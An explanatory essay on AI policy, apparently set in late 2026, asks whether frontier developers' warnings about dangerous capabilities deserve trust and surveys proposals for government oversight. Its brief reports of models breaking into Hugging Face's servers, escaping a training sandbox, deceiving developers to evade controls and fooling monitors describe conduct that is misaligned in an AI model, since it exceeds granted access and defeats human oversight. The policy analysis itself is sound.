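# Should AI Companies Be Trusted to Warn About Dangerous Capabilities? Developer Warnings, Their Critics and Government Oversight

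## What is a warning about dangerous capabilities, and why does it come from the companies?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have told the public and governments that AI systems may help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or may escape human control. In this debate, a warning is a developer's public or official statement that a current or future model has or may have a dangerous capability, or may act against instructions.

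A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. Four come up repeatedly: cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that in 2025 hackers used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies, and that Anthropic thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible. The concern about biological weapons is that a model could coach someone with little laboratory training through work that would otherwise require an expert's help. Loss of control means that a model goes beyond its task or defies instructions, as when OpenAI models under test in July 2026 broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Automated AI research means that models do the work of building their successors. Anthropic's chief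 executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already produce most of the code at the major AI companies. Automated research doesn't injure anyone by itself, but developers worry that it could shorten the time anyone has to notice and fix the other three.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, contains the text of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's 2025 law on frontier developers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human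 oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition seems to exclude a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a hacker closely directs the model, and it does not list automated AI research.

Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI model than with other available tools. A model that recites a published microbiology textbook gives no uplift, but one that can work out why a novice's experiment keeps failing may give a lot. SB 53 applies a similar idea by excluding risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

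A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capability levels trigger which safeguards. For instance, a company might promise to restrict who can use a model once tests show that it gives novices real help with a pathogen. In California, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish such a framework and follow it.

The same law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, and the definition could go out of date, so California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update it by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Among other things, the department must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify which models the definition covers.

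### Four claims in one word

People who argue about "the warnings" are often arguing about different things, because the word covers four claims:

1. The capability claim: the model can do X.
2. The conduct claim: someone will use it for X, or it will do X unasked.
3. The harm claim: severe harm will follow.
4. The policy claim: government should act.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *AI leaders beg*, a column for the news site Axios, that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The capability claim is therefore true, but the conduct claim is false for now because a thief could not practically run the attack.

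Suppose someone makes the attack practical and a criminal gang runs it. The conduct claim is then true. But if banks and browser makers have already moved to a different standard, the gang decrypts nothing valuable and the harm claim is false. If the gang empties millions of accounts before they switch, the harm claim is true, but that still does not establish the policy claim. Cryptographers responded to Anthropic's disclosure by forming an emergency review group, and if such a group can replace a broken standard faster than a legislature can pass a bill, a new statute might add nothing.

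The policy claim can also be right even if the harm claim is uncertain. People insure houses that will probably never burn, and a government can reasonably act on a small chance of a very large loss if the burden of acting is low enough. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about the size of that chance and that burden.

Real warnings usually combine several claims. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of taking over the entire internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more "without the necessary guardrails". This warning includes a forecast about capability, an estimate of harm and a hint about policy. Whether a swarm would actually take over the internet is a separate question, and a reader can accept one part of the warning while doubting another.

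### What developers know first, and what they don't

Companies have a large head start in learning what a model can do, because they have it before anyone else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use their strongest models internally, sometimes well before release, for tasks such as writing training code, generating data and evaluating other models. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. The company reported that staff became four times as productive on average with a preview version, a figure that outsiders had no means of producing.

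Developers also gain advance knowledge from internal tests and usage logs. Attempts to use Anthropic's models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that might have led to biological weapons passed through the company's own servers, so it could report in September 2026 that it had blocked them. Developers also keep the records of what went wrong. The public learned from OpenAI that the models in the Hugging Face break-in included one that the company described as "even more capable" than the version it had just released.

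Charnock and colleagues list the information they think developers should disclose about models in internal use, most of which outsiders cannot see. The list includes how long the models run without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitors. Developers acknowledge this gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked that labs rarely share data like the record he was releasing of how the company's models had improved in the first stage of training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what goes on inside those labs.

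The gap narrows once a model is public, because independent evaluators, meaning outside bodies that test developers' models or check their safety claims, can run their own tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, though they also found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. These tests happen after release and do not cover the models a company keeps to itself.

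Developers' head start shrinks quickly further along the chain. The conduct claim concerns both models and attackers, and developers are well placed to judge only the models. They can watch whether their own models act unasked, but they learn about attackers largely from those who use their products. That leaves out anyone working with a competitor's model or with one downloaded and run privately. Police, intelligence agencies and security firms know more about what criminals and hostile states want and how they choose their tools.

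The harm claim depends heavily on how fast hospitals patch their software, whether a DNA supplier screens its orders, and how soon a health service spots an outbreak. The people who run those defences know them better than an AI company does. A developer also has no special authority on the policy claim. Lawyers, economists and officials are the people to ask whether courts deter carelessness, or whether a regulator could hire the staff it would need. An executive may have sensible views on these questions, but access to an unreleased model doesn't make those views more reliable.

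### How a warning gets out, and who can check it

Companies give their most visible warnings in executives' essays and appearances before legislatures. Readers can assess the reasoning, but hardly anyone outside the company can check the private observations behind it, and a forecast about next year can't be checked until then.

System cards and risk reports are more specific. Developers publish a system card alongside a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, a developer assesses the dangers of its models and the strength of its protections. Evaluators can repeat some of the tests on a released model. In California, a large frontier developer that releases a frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe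 what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A company can also warn by delaying a model or offering it only to a few chosen organisations. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Organisations with early access can test a model themselves, but everyone else can see only that it has not been released, which could equally be because it is dangerous or because the company is short of chips.

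Under SB 53, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so only the officials who receive them can judge them, and the statute gives the office no power to test the models. Analysts at the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch". The federal government does have a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

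Finally, employees also give warnings on their own behalf. Two former Anthropic safety researchers did so in September 2026, and in November Axios reported that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Colleagues can confirm or dispute such accounts, and journalists can look for a second source, but the public usually cannot see the evidence. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious concerns about catastrophic risk to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

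### Three kinds of trust

Whether to trust a company's warning depends on three questions: do its people say what they believe (honesty), are their beliefs accurate (competence), and do they say everything that matters (completeness)?

A company can be honest about its systems and still be wrong. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If an Anthropic manager had vouched for that system a month earlier, the manager might have been honest but would have been wrong. Full access does not guarantee accuracy either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, reported that much of the evidence had several plausible readings and that Anthropic's own researchers were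 also significantly uncertain.

The same assessment shows why completeness must be considered separately. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing and roughly where. Developers may also leave things out to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer who admits to running models with little human supervision may invite scrutiny from regulators, and that no reporting format can fully remove that worry.

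The law also treats the three differently. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, but it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. People can also distrust a company for opposite reasons, since it might exaggerate a danger to impress investors or play one down to protect a launch.

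### The sceptics and the politics of late 2026

Sceptics often make two claims together: that the predicted catastrophes are overstated, and that existing law (criminal law, sector regulators, and liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused) can deal with whatever harm occurs. Neither claim implies the other. Someone who expects terrible cyberattacks can still think that prosecutors and lawsuits are the right response, and someone who finds the talk of catastrophe absurd can still think the law has gaps for smaller injuries. The first claim is about capability, conduct or harm, and the second is about policy. Both could be right even if every executive were sincere.

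David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", the bending of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry. He argued that large laboratories can afford fixed costs that would put the makers of small custom models out of business. He could be right even if the warnings are true, because a needed rule can still be written to suit the biggest firms.

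By the end of November 2026, the heads of several leading developers were asking for limits. Amodei (2026) outlined principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control.

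The US administration had rejected most new regulation. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and argued that restraints would help China overtake the United States (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, while House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Opinion did not divide cleanly by party. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Democrats, who had pressed for a stronger federal response, were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles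 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026), though the president could still veto any bill they passed.

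## What oversight have developers asked for, and how do they argue for it?

The developers' case for government oversight has five steps, although no company has laid it out in quite this form:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. Some of those capabilities could cause or enable a catastrophe.
3. Competition punishes a company that slows down alone.
4. Voluntary promises do not bind a company's rivals.
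5. Governments should therefore impose binding rules on every frontier developer.

Anthropic asserts all five. OpenAI has asserted versions of the first four and has been much less steady on the last.

### Who asserts what

The evidence for rapid progress is mostly about software. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that four years earlier models had struggled to produce one sensible line of code, but now did most of the programming at the leading developers. He thought one or two more years of the same trend would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, three months later, Amodei (2026) added that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two of his co-founders, had already said it was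 conceivable that AI would exceed experts in most fields within ten years.

Among catastrophic risks, Anthropic has the most evidence about cyberattacks. It says its Claude Mythos Preview model discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that defenders can use the same ability to secure their systems. In June, Amodei was more tentative about other dangers, saying that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from models acting on their own "may not be far behind". OpenAI's founders compared superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to nuclear energy and synthetic biology, arguing that society can't just react to problems with such technologies after they occur.

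OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful laboratories will fall behind, and it offers itself as an example. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

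Amodei agrees that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but he also believes in an opposing force he calls the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this works as well as he believes, caution has commercial benefits as well as costs, and the third premise is weaker than it looks. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Anthropic's legislative proposals but considers its safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks running both races at once is a poor bargain.

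Amodei has argued that voluntary promises are not enough since at least his first Senate testimony in 2023. In his latest version of the argument, quoted by Stanton, even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. By early 2025, at least 16 developers had promised to follow safety plans. As an international summit in Paris closed that February, Anthropic welcomed those promises but argued that governments needed to make companies disclose the plans. Outlook Business reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said that laboratories cannot deal with the risks alone and that he wants common standards.

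Even if all four premises are true, they show only that developers need some common constraint, not whether it should be an agency, a treaty or heavier penalties in court. For the argument to work, the constraint must also reach every rival that matters, and an American statute would not bind a laboratory in China. For China, Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and cracking down on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). He thinks these measures would leave the United States with a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety.

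Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the lead is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, and Lifland does not.

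### Licences and inspectors, 2023

The best-known early request for oversight is the one Altman made to a Senate committee on 16 May 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. He also suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some level of sophistication.

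Six days later OpenAI went further in its note on superintelligence. The founders proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. It would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their models. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit annual growth in frontier capability, and similar limits were at the centre of the debate three years later.

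In the note, OpenAI also said that models below a high threshold should not need licences or audits. It put the systems of 2023 below that threshold and judged their risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was asking governments to prepare strict rules for products it hadn't built yet, and those rules would have had little immediate effect on ChatGPT.

Amodei testified to the same committee in July 2023. He called the use of AI to produce biological weapons a "grave" medium-term threat to national security, according to *The Future is Here*, the law firm Crowell's account of the hearing. He asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, to set up testing and auditing for powerful new systems, and to fund research on how to measure what AI systems can do, because nobody yet knew how to test them well.

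By May 2025 Altman's emphasis had changed. At his first congressional appearance in two years, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported. The Washington Post reported that he called requiring government approval before releasing powerful models "disastrous" for the American lead. This does not flatly contradict his 2023 support for licensing, because a government can license a company without approving each of its models. But a senator who heard him then could reasonably have expected him to support some form of approval.

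### Anthropic's turn from disclosure to blocking

Anthropic moved in the other direction. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take or how best to test for them. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. A detailed law written too early might burden companies with paperwork and miss the real danger.

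Anthropic therefore settled on transparency rules, under which developers would disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write narrower rules. The company supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026. It also supported a federal transparency standard.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Amodei argued that the risks had arrived, and his main example was Mythos Preview. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground until they meet its standards. He also suggested that governments might need harsher measures if models came to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft.

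### What the June 2026 framework would require

Anthropic (2026) turned this position into a proposal called the *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a company that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 computing operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

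The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. The spending test would also cover a company that spends heavily on research but has no product to sell, which a revenue test alone would miss. Anthropic expects dangerous models may become cheaper to train, so it suggests a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

The framework addresses the four dangers that developers' warnings usually name: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development.

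Covered companies would publish a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it and certify every year that they had followed it. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic wants a reader of these reports to be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything the company knows. Companies would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk.

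Each company would have to bring in at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review stating any disagreement. Anthropic recognises that companies may pick the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic also admits that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

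Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Companies could not make intentionally false or materially misleading statements about their compliance, or punish staff who report concerns in good faith.

Anthropic is least definite about blocking authority, a government's legal power to stop a model from being trained, used or released. It offers "a range of options" and accepts that legislators might start with something lighter. In the version it describes, an agency could act in four situations:

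- The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from a deployed model, even with its safeguards working.

The agency could then fine the company, bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

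One optional safeguard against abuse would limit this power considerably by barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If government scientists concluded that a new model would help a novice make a pathogen, but the developer and a properly qualified evaluator both disagreed, the agency could not block the model as long as all the paperwork was in order. Another option would make the agency go to court for every remedy. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a regulator that makes its own safety judgements, but a legislature could follow Anthropic's framework closely and still create a much weaker one.

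In the second half of the framework, Anthropic asks governments to prepare for attacks that aren't prevented. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. It admits that it has far fewer ideas about how society could withstand a loss of control over AI.

### Slowing the frontier

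In September 2026 Amodei went beyond testing and argued for "pacing", which means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. In his view, trying to prevent later dangers by studying the weak models of that period would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, he argued, so researchers can now study those behaviors.

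His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second is harder because some agreements between competitors to slow down would be legally difficult and, Amodei said, would need government support.

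On 30 November he followed this with five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access inside the company. The last two principles would limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the whole industry could move.

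The new principles also widened the blocking power. Anthropic had written in June about stopping deployment, but in November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and use as well, through a defined administrative process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This would matter in a case like the one that led OpenAI to pause, when an agent escaped from a training sandbox, because a ban on release does not cover training.

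The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If a company finished such a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would stop it from using the model to write training code for the next one until 30 April. Its researchers could continue working with older models in the meantime.

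Lifland's group estimated that even if the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, the median delay to fully automated AI research would be only about two months. Under the same conditions, the automation of nearly all white-collar work would be delayed by about three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the proposal would slow progress without stopping it.

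Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time. Lifland estimates that keeping to 14 days throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. He thinks Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run matters less because the company's other research continues. He estimates that it causes a delay of two or three days, though he suspects that figure is slightly too low.

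In September, Amodei considered two ways to limit the whole industry. One was to cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, and the other was to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security. In November he preferred thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter for technology investors. Lifland prefers the computing cap because thresholds require someone to judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough, and he considers the science of risk assessment too immature to avoid disputes over those judgments. Parekh argues that the blocking power and the thresholds together come close to "a license to train". Such a license would go further than Altman's 2023 request in one respect, since an agency could stop a model before it existed.

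### OpenAI's limits without an enforcer

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future.

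To measure progress they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction, and OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

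Perplexity is a single number that is hard to dispute once everyone agrees on which text to use, but it is a poor guide to particular dangers. Two models can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in what they can do if one developer has trained its model further to work as an agent. The first threshold would therefore depend instead on whether people can still monitor what models do.

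OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. Its 2023 note had described an international inspectorate, but the new statement returned to the idea of a common limit on the frontier without including inspectors. This is a problem for OpenAI's own argument, because if careful companies fall behind when they slow down alone, they could also fall behind under an unenforced limit as soon as one competitor ignored it. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, so he may expect governments to become involved later.

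### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has mostly talked about international arrangements. In February 2025 he suggested a shared research centre for advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, alongside a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2026 he endorsed Britain's call for a global pact. He has been less specific than Anthropic about what a national agency could forbid.

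Microsoft asked for more oversight in 2023 than it has emphasised since. Its policy paper *Governing AI* backed licences for highly capable models and "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on advanced AI, promised in late 2025 a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people. That promise leaves open who would check the system.

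Meta has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, and it has often argued that rules should target harmful uses rather than the development of models. Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier developers train on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI, and said in 2025 that developers who want AI to be safe should build it in the open. A cap on computing power could directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, as Parekh points out, while capability thresholds would not.

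| Company | Testing and blocking | Limits on pace or capability | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory outside testing; government could block release and, since November 2026, internal training | 60 to 90 day wait and capability thresholds, both in law | Wants a federal minimum that states can exceed |
| OpenAI | Suggested licences in 2023; opposed approval before release in 2025 | Shared limits that rise as safeguards improve; no number or enforcer | Asked for federal preemption in 2025 |
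| Google | Hassabis suggested an international monitoring body | Hassabis endorsed a global pact on human control | Asked for federal preemption in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Backed licences for highly capable models in 2023 | Promises AI that serves people, without a proposed legal limit | Lobbyists sought a ban on state AI rules in 2025 |
| Meta | Objected to California's SB 1047; prefers rules on harmful uses | Has favoured open release of many models | Lobbyists sought a ban on state AI rules in 2025 |
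| Nvidia | Huang favours scrutiny through open development | Huang has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI | Huang opposes state-by-state rules |

### What the companies fought

Some companies that have asked for oversight have objected to actual bills. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also sent him objections.

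In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken the bill, objecting to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to a proposed new state agency. Wiener accepted several of its suggestions. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

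In 2024 Anthropic opposed giving California the power to act before harm occurred, but two years later it asked the federal government to take such a power. Amodei's account of the Collingridge dilemma could explain the change, and the arrival of Mythos Preview between the two requests supports that explanation. By that reasoning, though, the right time for strict rules depends on when the danger becomes clear, and in 2024 the developers were best placed to foresee it.

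OpenAI drew a similar contrast in Europe. In May 2023, within days of the company's first Senate testimony, Altman said that it might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said it had no plans to leave. Time magazine reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The final act puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help them comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, though Google warned that the act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

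Developers disagree most sharply over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and Google also asked for preemption. That June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times because Congress had no federal law to replace the state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December Huang sided with the companies and said that separate state rules would bring the industry to a halt.

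Anthropic's 2026 framework would let Congress displace state law only after passing a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and only on the functions that law covered. Child safety and consumer protection, for example, would stay with the states. In November Amodei said that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI had sought something much closer to a ceiling in August 2025, when it asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if the developer had signed a federal testing agreement or the European code.

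The same dispute has moved into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group favours a single national policy, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees to support industry-friendly candidates. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The November statement Brockman signed with Altman did not ask Congress to pass national rules, though he could favour such rules and oppose state ones without contradiction.

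## Does a company gain by warning, and can a self-interested warning still be informative?

Critics have suggested four ways an AI developer could gain by warning about its own products. It could help bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, advertise how powerful its models are, draw attention away from harm that AI already does, or influence how governments regulate it. Each suspicion has decent replies, but none works in every case. Critics less often mention that companies also have strong reasons to keep quiet about danger.

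### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Fixed costs suit the strategy because they don't grow with sales. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, while one with $40 million loses half. If the smaller company closes, the larger one can charge the smaller company's former customers more.

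David Sacks's complaint about fixed costs depends partly on how many models a company makes. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that large laboratories can absorb the costs "especially when their product is a single model family". Many businesses use small custom models, and a supplier that builds fifty of them might need fifty risk assessments. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs AI education and investment companies, made a related charge in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release model weights for anyone to download.

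The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies. California's SB 53 and Anthropic's June framework both impose their main duties only on very large companies, and most makers of small custom models would fall far below the thresholds.

This reply fails if legislators later lower the thresholds, and they may have good reasons to. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. The capability-based threshold Anthropic has suggested for the future could cover a startup. Legislators would then have to choose between exempting some dangerous models and imposing the costs that Sacks describes.

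### Danger as advertising

Ng also thinks some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors. He joked that if a technology could destroy the world, "it has to be worth a lot!"

This suspicion grew in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned and called for a pause in development. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the companies treated his resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they needed new capital.

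One announcement can be both a warning and an advertisement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, explained how the company was strengthening its safeguards and said that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. A hospital's security team would see that possibility as a threat, but it might also make investors think OpenAI had a product that nobody else did.

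The share sales can't explain why the warnings began, since Amodei was already warning the Senate in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. A coming share sale could still affect when and how strongly a company warns.

Lawsuits give companies a reason not to advertise this way. If a developer says publicly that its model could help someone attack a hospital, and someone then uses it to attack one, the victims' lawyers can cite the warning as evidence that the developer foresaw the danger. A company that only wanted to show off its model could publish scores on programming and mathematics tests without creating such evidence.

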